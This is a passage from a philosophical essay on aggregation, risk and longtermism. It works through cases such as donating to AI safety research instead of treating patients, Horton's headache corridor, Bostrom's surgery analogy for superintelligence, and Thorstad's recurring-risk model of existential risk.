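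The 1-in-100,000 figure in the last row might also reflect the size of the donation rather than the quality of the research. Even if the engineering is reliable, someone who pays a hundred-thousandth of the cost of the volcano project may have only about a 1-in-100,000 chance of determining whether it goes ahead. To compare AI safety with volcano defences fairly, we would need to know how well a fully funded AI safety research programme would work.

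### Useless projects in useful programmes

Curran concedes two problems with judging whole programmes. The first is that a programme might have only a 70 per cent chance of saving lives and yet seem well worth considering. A strict non-aggregationist would have to reject it, because a claim discounted by 30 per cent is weaker than Donald's.

One could accept this, since the method at least justifies programmes that are almost certain to save someone, or one could switch to partial aggregation. A claim at 70 per cent of full strength is presumably relevant to Donald's, and millions of such claims would easily outweigh his. If a claim need only be a tenth as strong as its competitor to be relevant, 211 volcano projects would be enough to reach that threshold.

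The second problem is that a good programme can justify useless additions. Suppose a government has a programme of 6,000 volcano projects, and an official proposes adding a ceremony to calm the volcanoes. The enlarged programme still has a 95 per cent chance of saving lives, so it still passes the test. Curran says an addition must not undermine the programme or take resources from people whose claims are at least as strong and as numerous as those supporting the programme. But the second condition is very weak when the programme protects millions of people. Arthur's research could be added to the programme at the expense of his ten patients, because there are only ten of them.

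A test of how much each project adds to the others would exclude the ceremony, but it would also exclude the volcano projects. The last of the 6,000 volcano projects raises the chance of saving anyone by only about one in 40,000, much less than the one in 2,000 that wasn't enough to outweigh Donald's claim. Expected value distinguishes the two, because each volcano project saves 5,000 lives in expectation and the ceremony saves none, but using it requires adding up the citizens' small reductions in risk.

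### When each act is wrong but the series is right

Judging whole programmes also means that a series of acts can be permissible even though each act would be wrong on its own. Suppose each lottery in Grand Lottery has 2,000 tickets. If an official can either save 6,000 people or take a ticket in each of 6,000 lotteries, she may take the tickets, which give her a 95 per cent chance of saving at least 100,000 people and save 300,000 in expectation. But if she faces 6,000 choices in a row between saving one person and taking one ticket, and judges each choice separately, she has to save the one person every time and so saves only 6,000 people.

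Philosophers usually see this as a problem for ex post views. Curran lists it among their drawbacks in her 2025 article, but in the chapter she relies on it to justify protecting the city.

A related argument comes from Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?* Some moral theories, including standard ex post versions of egalitarianism, sometimes tell us not to do what is best in expectation for everyone in a group. Hare thinks they are mistaken. We can see why by applying his argument to Frick's second vaccine, which carries a 0.1 per cent risk of death, when the alternative is a vaccine that leaves every child with a limp:

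1. A doctor treating one child may do what is best for her in expectation, which is to give her the second vaccine.
2. A doctor who makes this choice for a million children, one after another, has thereby chosen the second vaccine for the whole group.
3. If each of these choices is permissible, so is making all of them.
4. A government may therefore choose the second vaccine for all the children at once, even though about 1,000 of them will die.

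The first step is hard to deny, since the choice affects nobody else. An ex post theorist who rejects the conclusion will probably have to deny the third step and explain why it is wrong to combine choices that are each fine individually.

Hare's conclusion doesn't settle what the government should do in Natural Disaster, because protecting the city is worse for Donald. But the third step suggests a similar principle, that if each act in a series is required, the whole series is required too. If the official must save the one life in each of 6,000 choices, then by this principle she must save all 6,000 people rather than choose the programme. Curran's first suggestion therefore depends on rejecting the principle.

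### Horton's argument for full aggregation

Partial aggregationists face a similar problem when people repeatedly take small risks, as in Lazar's headache example. Dougherty (2013) had already argued in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that nobody can consistently deny that headaches can outweigh a life and still expose a person to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache.

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, develops a similar conflict into an argument for full aggregation. Wu restates it using three cases, in which a "zillion" is some enormous number:

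- **Single headache:** You can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, but there is a one-in-a-zillion chance that this will kill someone else.
- **Many headaches:** Snapping your fingers will cure a zillion headaches but kill one random member of another group of a zillion people.
- **Corridor:** You walk past a zillion pairs of rooms, with a button between each pair. Pressing a button cures the headache of the person on the left and gives the person on the right a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets. After you have passed all the rooms, someone draws a ticket and kills its holder, if it has one.

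All the tickets in the corridor belong to the same lottery, so if you press every button, exactly one person is certain to die. The argument then has five premises:

1. You may snap your fingers in the first case. People routinely impose tiny risks on others to help someone, for example by driving to buy aspirin.
2. You may not snap your fingers in the second case, because no number of headaches can outweigh a life.
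3. Pressing any one button in the corridor is morally equivalent to snapping your fingers in the first case, so you may press each button.
4. If you may press each button, you may press them all.
5. If you may press them all, you may bring about the same result in the second case by snapping your fingers once.

The first, third, fourth and fifth premises together contradict the second. Horton concludes that the only plausible response is to accept full aggregation, which means rejecting the second premise.

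Wu shows that partial aggregationists can't avoid the problem by changing their view about risk. Suppose they think that saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life, and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving one arm, but saving any number of fingers never outweighs saving a life. A rescuer knows that on each of three successive days she will have to choose between two islands.

| Day | First island | Second island | Whom to save |
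|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | The arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | The fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | The life |

If she follows these verdicts, she saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, half as many of each as if she had saved the first island each day. Hart accepts that combining groups can reverse the verdicts about them, but here the rescuer can see from the start that her choices will lead to a much worse result.

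### One choice at a time, or the whole plan

Wu thinks the contradiction comes from combining two ways of making decisions over time. On the Immediate Perspective, you consider only the effects of your current choice, including its effects on your later options. On the Planning Perspective, you consider every available series of choices and pick one with the best overall result. Horton's third premise fits the Immediate Perspective and his fifth fits the Planning Perspective. A partial aggregationist can avoid the contradiction by accepting only one of the two perspectives.

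Wu argues that we already have reason to doubt that choices justified one at a time are also justified together. Suppose you are attached to a machine that gives electric shocks. Each time you turn it up one level, you get $10,000 and feel barely any extra pain. Each turn seems worth it, but after 1,000 turns you have $10 million and are in excruciating pain, and you would rather have neither.

Similarly, morality might require you to suffer one more second of great pain to spare a hundred people an hour of it, without requiring you to suffer for decades to help any number of people in this way. (Wu describes 20,000 seconds as about five and a half decades. It is actually about five and a half hours, so the series would have to be much longer.)

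These comparisons show that other views besides partial aggregation have this problem. Someone who thinks the preferences in the shock case are irrational may not find this reassuring, and Wu acknowledges that such preferences are far more controversial than partial aggregation.

Horton also objects to each perspective separately. Suppose that on Monday the rescuer has the extra option of saving all three of the first islands at once. Under the Immediate Perspective, she should take that option, but without it she should save the other three islands one by one. It seems strange that which islands she should save depends on whether she can save the first three with a single choice.

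The Planning Perspective also seems strange. It implies that if the rescuer has a weak heart and might die after Monday, whether she should save the two lives or the 40 arms depends on how likely she is to survive until Wednesday.

Wu replies that each objection assumes the other perspective is correct, so a partial aggregationist should choose between them. Choosing makes the view consistent, but both objections still seem reasonable. A full aggregationist can keep the intuitions behind both, because under full aggregation the two perspectives recommend the same choices.

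Curran's programmes raise the same difficulty. On the Planning Perspective, whether an official may protect the first city depends on whether the government will go on to protect thousands of others. If she expects her successor to cancel the programme, she should treat Donald instead. On the Immediate Perspective, she should treat a patient every time if the projects come up one by one, but she may protect all the cities if parliament combines the projects in a single bill. The citizens could reasonably complain that their safety shouldn't depend on how parliament schedules its votes.

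Wu tentatively suggests that the Immediate Perspective may apply when each choice affects different people, and the Planning Perspective when the choices affect the same person repeatedly. This suggestion would fit the idea that people are separate, but it would count against considering Curran's programmes together, because she designed them to cover different people in different places. It works better for the official who kept saving one resident's finger until everyone in her city had a 63 per cent chance of dying. The same people bore the risk each time, so the official had good reason to consider her choices as a whole.

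Arthur has only one donation to make, so he cannot appeal to a series of his own donations from either perspective. He could see himself as part of a group of donors, but if they all protect the same country, the whole group still has at most a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone.

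## How the verdict changes with who pays, who creates the risk and how large the reduction is

In Arthur's case, the research benefits the citizens but results in the patients' deaths. Arthur didn't create the danger, and he can reduce it only very slightly. Changing any of these features can change the verdict.

### When the people at risk pay

Suppose the citizens pay for the research themselves. If it costs $1 million, each of the 100 million citizens pays one cent for a half-micromort reduction in risk, which is worth about $5 at the value of a statistical life used earlier. Each citizen gains as long as the research costs less than $5 per person, or $500 million in total.

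An ex ante view can approve of this without summing claims across people. Each citizen has a claim in favour of the research, and nobody who pays has a claim to keep her cent instead. Each is buying a better prospect for herself, so it doesn't matter that the risk is shared or that the research will almost certainly save nobody.

But everyone has to gain, and $5 is the average value of the reduction. A poor citizen might value half a micromort at 50 cents. If the research costs $3 a head, she loses $2.50, while a rich neighbour who values the same reduction at $20 gains $17. The research passes a cost-benefit test because total gains exceed total losses. A non-aggregationist has to ask whether losing $2.50 matters more to the poor citizen than gaining $17 does to the rich one, and it easily could. Charging people according to income would help, since richer people are generally willing to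 pay more for safety.

Shulman and Thornley rely on a similar idea when they argue that voters would accept their package of protections. They write that policies guided by citizens' own willingness to pay tend not to require people to pay much more than is in their interest. By their cautious estimates, the package costs about $1,200 per American and provides safety worth about $1,570 to the average American alive today. They contrast this with a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. Under such a policy, the government might raise taxes on consumption, cut Social Security and medical care, and pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation.

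People don't buy this safety for themselves because someone who works for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. A tax solves that problem within a country, and an agreement can solve it between countries. On the cautious figures, the United States shouldn't spend $1 trillion alone to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but a group of countries could each gain by sharing the cost.

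None of this settles what the citizens owe the ten patients. Every citizen is better off with the research than with her cent, but the same money could pay for the patients' treatment instead. Each patient's claim to the treatment is still about two million times as strong as any citizen's claim to the research.

### Three dollars each to save Mary

A critic of Rethink Priorities' report on contractualism and charity pushed this problem much further with the example of Mary, who has a rare disease that will almost certainly cause her a painful death. Curing her would cost a billion dollars, which a tax of about $3 on each of 330 million Americans would cover. Nobody's loss of $3 is remotely comparable to Mary's death, so contractualism seems to require the tax. The critic concluded that contractualism is a bad guide to dividing limited resources among strangers.

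The conclusion looks worse when we ask what else the billion dollars could buy. The critic pointed out that $3 is close to the price of a malaria net.

| Use of the billion dollars | Reduction in each beneficiary's risk of death | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Curing Mary | almost 1 | 1 |
| Nets for 330 million children | at most 0.003 | at most 990,000 |
| A four-hundredth of Shulman and Thornley's package | 0.0000014 | about 450 Americans |

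The critic thought the average net has a much smaller effect than the 0.003 in the table, and that the nets together might save tens or hundreds of thousands of lives. The last row assumes that the package's effect is proportional to spending, and excludes people in other countries.

On a non-aggregative ex ante view, the state should choose Mary over both alternatives. The last row is awkward for this view in a new way, because the people who would pay would also be safer. For $3, each American would get a reduction of 1.4 micromorts, worth about $14 to her. She has good reason to agree to this, but on this view the state should spend her $3 on Mary instead.

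The verdict also depends on when people decide. Suppose nobody is ill yet, but everyone knows that exactly one American will get the disease. Each person has a one-in-330-million chance of being the patient, and removing that risk is worth about three cents to her. Paying $3 each to insure against it would be a bad deal for everyone, so an ex ante view rejects the plan. Once Mary falls ill, the same view requires everyone to pay. All Americans would have had better prospects if they had agreed beforehand to let the patient die, but nobody could justify it to Mary if they kept that agreement.

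Contractualists can reply that Scanlon's test applies to principles, which cover all similar cases. About three million Americans die every year. If doctors could save one in a hundred of them at a billion dollars each, it would cost about $90,000 per American per year, more than the country's GDP per person. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that expensive. This is a good reason to limit spending on rescues, but it doesn't explain why the first $3 should go to nets or AI safety before it goes to Mary.

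Citizens might also want to pay for Mary's cure. Shulman and Thornley argue that cost-benefit analysis should count what people will pay to uphold their moral commitments. They cite a Department of Justice analysis of access for wheelchair users, according to which the regulation would be worthwhile even if everybody else valued it at only pennies each. If Americans would gladly give $3 each for Mary, her cure could pass this kind of analysis. She would then get it because people wanted to help, not because she had a claim strong enough to make them pay.

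### Citizens who might live for centuries

All these figures assume that a citizen who dies loses an ordinary lifespan, but she might lose much more. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), that some people alive today may have most of their expected well-being more than a hundred years ahead of them.

Their simplest example is a treatment that stops ageing. In 2019, about 0.13 per cent of 30-year-old Americans died. Someone who faced that risk every year for ever would have a life expectancy of about 770 years and a 27 per cent chance of living for another 1,000 years. If the treatment has more than an 8 per cent chance of working for a 30-year-old, she can expect more years of life after the next 100 years than during them.

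Gustafsson and Kosonen get much larger numbers by considering uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer. If a person survives as her upload, and can survive as many uploads at once, her future could contain an enormous amount of well-being. This assumes that simulations can be conscious and that surviving as two copies can be better for her than surviving as one. Both assumptions are controversial. They argue that even a small probability is enough, so the worries about tiny chances of vast benefits also apply to their conclusion.

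They then claim that views on which we should minimise the strongest complaint would lead to longtermism, because the strongest complaints will come from people with these long futures. That doesn't follow in Arthur's case, because the patients could also live for centuries if he saves them. Longer lives strengthen the claims on both sides but leave the ratio at two million to one.

The citizens have a stronger claim if the patients will die fairly soon even with treatment. If treatment gives each patient ten more years and each citizen can expect 770, halving a one-in-a-million risk adds about three and a half hours to a citizen's life expectancy, compared with about ten minutes for someone with forty years left. A citizen would have to expect 20 million years of life to match a patient's ten years. She might live that long if she were uploaded, but stopping ageing wouldn't be enough.

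Gustafsson and Kosonen note that someone who cares about living for centuries should be more willing to take existential risks with AI, because rapid progress may bring life extension in time for her to benefit.

### Creating a risk

If Arthur treats the patients, he fails to protect the citizens from a danger that somebody else created. Suppose instead that a company builds the system that puts the country at risk. It can spend money on safety work that halves the one-in-a-million risk, or give the same amount to a hospital to treat the ten patients. The numbers are the same as Arthur's, but it seems wrong for the company to choose the patients, just as it would be wrong for a driver to put off repairing her brakes to give more to charity.

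The usual explanation is that we have a stricter duty not to endanger people than to help them. A citizen has no more at stake than before, but she can now object to what the company is doing to her. Philosophers have tried to explain this objection, given that the company will almost certainly not harm her.

- Sven Ove Hansson begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, draws on this idea. An absolute right would rule out driving, so Hansson has to say when an exception is allowed. His answer is roughly that the risk must belong to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.
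- John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy in his book *Imposing Risk* (2017). Someone who endangers you closes off options that would otherwise have been safe, even if you never come to any harm.
- Rahul Kumar, a contractualist, thinks a person is wronged when others violate what she can legitimately expect of them. This doesn't require harm either.

Driving fits Hansson's condition fairly well, since most people both endanger others by driving and benefit from a system that allows it. AI development fits it less well because, although the public gets useful products, most people impose no comparable risk in return, and the company decides how much danger everyone will face. Oberdiek's account gives each citizen a weaker objection, because one micromort hardly narrows anyone's options, although nobody can avoid the risk by moving elsewhere in the country.

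Benefits to the people exposed can justify some risks. If the AI system is worth more than $10 to every citizen over her lifetime, everyone's prospects improve despite the extra micromort. Curran reasons similarly when she accepts the flight path that slightly endangers an islander, although there the benefits go to the passengers. But a company isn't excused from making a product safer just because the product is worth its risk. If halving the risk would add one cent to the price, every customer would do better to pay the cent, and she could reasonably reject a principle that let the company leave the risk as it was.

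Knutsson adds that whether a risk is justified depends on the kind of benefit it brings. On his view, a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital may slightly increase the danger to pedestrians to give the passenger a good chance of avoiding chronic pain, but not merely to make somebody's pleasure more intense. He calls more intense pleasure a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. By this standard, a company has a better excuse for endangering people if it is trying to cure diseases than if it is making life more enjoyable for people who are already doing well. The distinction is hard to apply because even entertainment can relieve boredom, as Knutsson points out.

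Knutsson also lists whether the exposed person consents, whether she is the one who benefits, and who makes the decision. In the company's case, the public hasn't consented, and the owners get much of the profit and make the decision. These considerations all count against the company, but he doesn't combine them into a rule for when a risk is small enough to be acceptable.

### Russian roulette or risky surgery

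The strongest case for imposing a large risk is that the people exposed to it would otherwise die. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that they should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

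The basic calculation is simple. If someone has *a* years left without superintelligence and *b* years left if it goes well, and a catastrophe would kill her immediately, launching it raises her life expectancy as long as the probability of catastrophe is below

1 − *a*/*b*.

The table uses 770 years for *b*, the figure from the anti-ageing example. The last column assumes that the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, so each extra year adds less value than the one before.

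| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if every year counts equally | Highest acceptable risk if extra years count for less |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.7% | 88.6% |
| 50 | 93.5% | 74.5% |
| 75 | 90.3% | 68.8% |

The simplest version of Bostrom's model allows risks of up to 97 per cent. His later models include progress in safety, time discounting, differences in the quality of life and the declining value of extra years. Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, presumably because people who are old or ill can't wait. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

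One critic described this as a deal that kills 97 per cent of people to extend the lives of the other 3 per cent. The reply was that the simple model only shows when life expectancy rises, and leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed. The critic's description also changes the pattern of deaths. In a shared catastrophe, there is a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that nobody does. Each person's ex ante prospects are the same in both versions, but in the critic's version billions of people are certain to die, and on an ex post view they would have full claims against the launch.

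Other objections concern what the calculation leaves out. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a reader argued that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. The reader added that others would quote the paper in favour of acceleration regardless of its disclaimers. A reply in the thread said that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible moral view and is worth studying separately. The paper's preface also warns that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

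In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as a case for acceleration, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and one of the people whose interests the paper counts, but he worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65 and does not want to take that risk.

A surgeon has to respect a patient's refusal, even of an operation that is clearly in the patient's interest, and other patients can still choose to have it. A few developers building superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who refused. The surgery comparison therefore supports the claim that the gamble could be good for people, but it doesn't show that a developer may take it for them. The claim also depends on the survivors getting the treatment. If only the rich could afford it, most of the people exposed to the risk would gain very little.

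People would also disagree about which odds are worth taking. The last column of the table shows that, at an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, launching is good for the person with ten years left and bad for the other two. So even setting consent aside, the gamble doesn't benefit everybody.

### A reduction of one percentage point

Arthur's research makes only a tiny difference to anyone. Some of Curran's critics objected that the risk in her example is tiny to begin with, while many of the risks that longtermists worry about are much larger. She replies that the claims are weak because the reduction in risk is small. This is right on the ex ante view, since lowering a 10 per cent risk by half a micromort gives each citizen exactly the same claim as in Arthur's case.

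Curran allows two exceptions. A few long-term projects, such as leaving money in trust, might have a high probability of success. And people who face a large risk may be badly off enough to deserve extra weight. The second exception wouldn't help Arthur's citizens against the patients, whose prospects are much worse.

Her reply leaves open how to judge larger reductions. A law or an international pause on dangerous systems might lower a 10 per cent risk to 9 per cent. Each person's claim would be a hundredth as strong as a claim against certain death, and 20,000 times as strong as a claim to Arthur's research.

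| Reduction in each citizen's risk | Patient's claim compared with a citizen's | Expected lives saved, country of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 percentage points (Arthur) | 2,000,000 to 1 | 50 |
| 0.055 percentage points (Shulman and Thornley's package) | 1,800 to 1 | 55,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 100 to 1 | 1 million |
| 10 percentage points | 10 to 1 | 10 million |

A strictly non-aggregative ex ante view favours a single patient in every row. On this view, a state that could either treat her or lower everyone's risk by ten percentage points would have to treat her. It is hard to believe that any government should act this way.

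Partial aggregationists have to decide whether a 1 per cent risk of death is serious enough to weigh against a death. Curran's example, in which Harry would have to cross a road to help a choking child, doesn't settle this, because the risk of crossing is tiny. A 1 per cent risk of death is about the risk of having a thousand general anaesthetics, and it takes nearly five months off the life expectancy of someone with forty years left. Many people would think Harry could refuse to run a risk that large.

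If Harry may refuse, the citizens' claims pass the Sacrifice Test. They may still not be relevant, because Curran presents the test as necessary but not sufficient. Rethink Priorities would probably say they aren't, since it judges in its report that Amy's one-in-two risk outweighs 200 other people's one-in-100 risks. Someone who counts only claims at least a tenth as strong as the strongest would agree. But if a hundredth is enough, the citizens' claims add up to a million deaths, and the law easily outweighs ten patients.

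### The donor and the state

Even if the law deserves support, a donor who wants to campaign for it may be in the same position as Arthur. Suppose passing the law would take 20,000 donations the size of Arthur's, and each donation raises the chance of success by the same amount. One donation then lowers each citizen's risk by a twenty-thousandth of a percentage point, or half a micromort.

| Decision | Patients who could be treated instead | Expected lives saved by the law | Patient's claim compared with a citizen's |
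|---|---|---|---|
| One donation | 10 | 50 | 2,000,000 to 1 |
| All 20,000 donations | 200,000 | 1 million | 100 to 1 |

The ratio of expected lives is five to one in both rows, so the option with the higher expected value is the same for one donor as for all of them together. A partial aggregationist who thinks a hundredth of a death is relevant would tell the donors as a group to pay for the campaign, but each donor separately to treat ten patients. If every donor treated patients, the law would never pass.

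Arthur couldn't solve this problem by joining other donors, because his country's whole risk was only one in a million. Here the donations protect the same people from a much larger risk, so together they can make each citizen a good deal safer. So it seems reasonable for a donor to see herself as contributing to the group's project, provided that enough others are likely to contribute, since her donation alone would achieve almost nothing.

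A legislature can weigh the full percentage-point reduction in risk for each citizen against the law's cost, without dividing the law into donations. If the cost is slower software and higher prices, each citizen's gain in safety will probably be worth more to her than what she gives up, and the law can be acceptable on all the views. A developer who loses money also has a claim, but it is doubtful that he is entitled to profits that depend on endangering everyone else.

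A pause is harder to justify if it delays medical advances that would save people's lives. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, waiting a year lowers this to 9 per cent, and everybody still alive after a successful launch gets a very long life. A healthy 30-year-old has a 0.13 per cent chance of dying during the year, so waiting raises her chance of a long life from 90 to 90.9 per cent. For a seriously ill person with a 10 per cent chance of dying that year, waiting lowers the chance of a long life from 90 to 81.9 per cent.

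He loses about nine times as much as she gains, so a non-aggregative ex ante view opposes the pause, however many healthy people there are. Full aggregation supports the pause. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, so waiting would raise the average person's chance of a long life by about 0.3 percentage points, or around 26 million more long lives in expectation.

The sick man's claim is this strong only because the example assumes that superintelligence would cure him almost at once. If a cure took decades, he would lose very little by waiting. He would also be asking others to bear a risk, because the launch that might save him would endanger everyone else. Knutsson's driver may hurry to the hospital because she adds only slightly to each pedestrian's risk, whereas launching a year early would add a percentage point to everyone's risk.

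## When the people protected are not yet born

In the cases so far, everyone Arthur could protect was already alive. A catastrophe that killed all of humanity would also prevent every later generation from existing, and longtermists think this is the main reason to worry about it.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) considers several scenarios for how many people are still to come, four of which are shown in the table. The last column assumes that Arthur's risk reduction of five in ten million applies to the extinction of all humanity, and multiplies the number of future lives by that reduction.

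| Scenario | How long humanity lasts | Future lives | Expected future lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 50 million |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| Milky Way, with conscious digital minds | 10 trillion years | 10⁴⁵ | 5 × 10³⁸ |

If we count only people alive today, the research would save 4,150 lives in expectation. Even the figure in the first row of the table is about 12,000 times as large. On that row's estimate, the research would have to lower the risk of extinction by only one in ten trillion to match the treatment of ten patients.

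Nobody knows which scenario is right, but the largest ones contribute most to the expected number of future lives. A 50 per cent chance that humanity has no future only halves that number, while a 0.01 per cent chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it. Anyone worried about fanaticism will distrust the 10³² figure, but the first row doesn't depend on it.

Nick Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people will live in that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves 100 million lives in expectation.

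None of this strengthens any individual's claim. Each of the hundred trillion people in the first row gains at most an extra five-in-ten-million chance of living, which is no more than each citizen gains in Arthur's original case.

### Risk that returns every century

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that even someone willing to add up everyone's welfare should reject sums like Bostrom's, because the people counted in them will exist only if humanity also survives all later dangers.

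If the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*N*. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk per century must be below about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, which doesn't quite fit his formula.) Toby Ord puts the risk by 2100 at one in six. So a seemingly tiny change of 10⁻⁸ in the risk over the whole period could require the risk per century to fall by a factor of about 90,000 and stay that low.

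*High risk, low reward* develops the point with a simple model taken from Ord. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999. Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing later risks. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the centuries that follow. The action raises the chance of surviving by *fr*, so its value is *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

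In this calculation, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2 per cent risk. Removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century.

Arthur's research lowers the risk by a fixed amount, so its value is *v*/*r* multiplied by five in ten million. Here are the results if ten billion people live in each century.

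| Risk of extinction per century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Expected lives saved by the research |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 billion | 25,000 |
| 1% | 1 trillion | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 trillion | 5 million |
| 0.01% | 100 trillion | 50 million |

The more dangerous the world is, the less a fixed reduction in risk is worth, because the people it saves probably won't have many descendants. This model makes it hard to believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, as many longtermists do.

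They could reply that later centuries will be better or more populous. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 times the present century when the risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 times when it is 20 per cent. A more promising reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. If the risk is 20 per cent in this century and the next, and 0.1 per cent after that, the research would save about 4 million expected lives. *High risk, low reward* argues that there is little evidence for such a fall.

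Thorstad also questions the population figures. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over five in 1965, and in many countries the average is well below two. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the global average settles at 1.66, no more than 20 to 30 billion people have yet to be born. If there are 30 billion future people and no later risks, the research saves 15,000 of them in expectation.

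Even after these corrections, the research is worth far more than treating ten patients, but Arthur's case assumes that safety takes very few resources. For real projects, the corrections can reverse the ranking. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion on protection against biological threats. In one of their models, the money saves a year of life for every $18 to $50. Thorstad recalculates the cost assuming that the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent per century and that the spending helps only in this century. It rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

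However, the corrections matter less if we are unsure which model is right. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that the risk will stay at 20 per cent, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will be 0.01 per cent, should expect about a trillion lives if humanity survives this century. That is 21 times as many as if they were certain of the 20 per cent figure. Expected value therefore depends heavily on small chances of a long and safe future, which are the hardest to estimate.

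Recurring risk also weakens the claims of people in the distant future. If each century carries a 20 per cent risk, someone living ten centuries later would gain only about a tenth as much from the research as someone in the next century, because humanity would have to survive those ten centuries too.

### Reliable small benefits

Curran's argument against longtermism depends on how little we can do to change a future person's prospects. Heikkinen gives an example in which the benefits to future people are reliable. Lisa must spend $1 million from a will on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life, or she can set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. On an anti-aggregative view, she should save the one person, while Heikkinen thinks a strong longtermist would choose the foundation.

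Longtermists might answer that they care about extinction, not minor ailments. Heikkinen suggests that humanity's survival could be like Lisa's foundation. Being brought into existence may be good for a person, but plausibly not as good as being freed from extreme poverty. Preventing extinction would then moderately benefit each of an enormous number of people.

In a second example, Sarah also has $1 million. She can give it to GiveDirectly, which will hand cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work on AI has a tiny chance of greatly improving a vast number of future lives. Heikkinen judges claims ex ante and concludes that Sarah should choose GiveDirectly.

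But this conclusion depends on the AI research not being overwhelmingly better in expectation, because Heikkinen follows Johann Frick in letting a large enough difference in expected value outweigh individual claims. Longtermists typically say that the research is overwhelmingly better. For someone with Frick's view, Thorstad's corrections could therefore determine whether the conclusion holds.

Heikkinen considers whether longtermists could limit their view to cases where future people's claims are about as strong as those of people alive now. They might then focus on preventing futures with extreme suffering. But larger benefits in the far future tend to be less certain, so few of their projects would qualify. Heikkinen thinks they would do better to argue for full aggregation.

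### Looking for the strongest claim

Moreno starts from John Taurek's view that saving five people is no better than saving one. Following the philosopher Weyma Lübbe, she would give each side a 50 per cent chance, since that is the highest chance everyone can have equally.

At first, this view seems to favour the far future. A donor who ignores how many people are helped should look for the person with the strongest claim, who is probably the one with the most to gain or the worst life. Since most people have yet to be born, that person will probably live in the future.

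But we may not be able to help her. Moreno argues that extinction and misaligned AI are shared risks, affecting all future people together, so judging them ex post doesn't make the case for protecting the far future much stronger than judging them ex ante does.

She concludes that non-aggregationists should probably focus on the near to medium term. Many more people will live in the next few centuries than are alive now, some of them with very strong claims, and we may still have a reasonable chance of helping them. She also allows for work on extinction risks if it is likely enough to succeed.

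Moreno thinks that people who don't yet know which group they will be in can all agree to a policy of saving the greater number, because it improves everyone's chances. But people alive today already know that they belong to the present generation, so they would be agreeing to lose every time their interests conflicted with those of future people.

### When the stakes are very high

Greaves and MacAskill think their conclusion about what is best also settles what we ought to do. They argue that moral constraints give way when enough is at stake, an idea Andreas Mogensen has called the Stakes Principle. For example, it is normally wrong to lie, but you should lie to a murderer if that will save ten people. If the far future matters as much as they think, the stakes are high enough to override whatever would normally stop us from doing what is best.

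Heikkinen replies that the familiar examples don't require any summing, because each of the ten people has much more to lose than the murderer, who is only told a lie. If letting one person die ensured that nobody in the history of the universe ever broke a fingernail, the total harm prevented might be enormous, but it would consist entirely of trivial losses. Someone who denies that such losses can together outweigh a death will also deny that they raise the stakes in the relevant sense. The principle therefore assumes the kind of summing it was supposed to justify.

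This is a good reply to the principle in its general form, but extinction is a harder case because people alive at the time would die. Lazar compares the possible losses before discounting them for probability, and someone who does this can accept that the stakes are high without worrying about fingernails. Curran discounts first, so on that approach each person's stake in a tiny reduction of the risk remains tiny.

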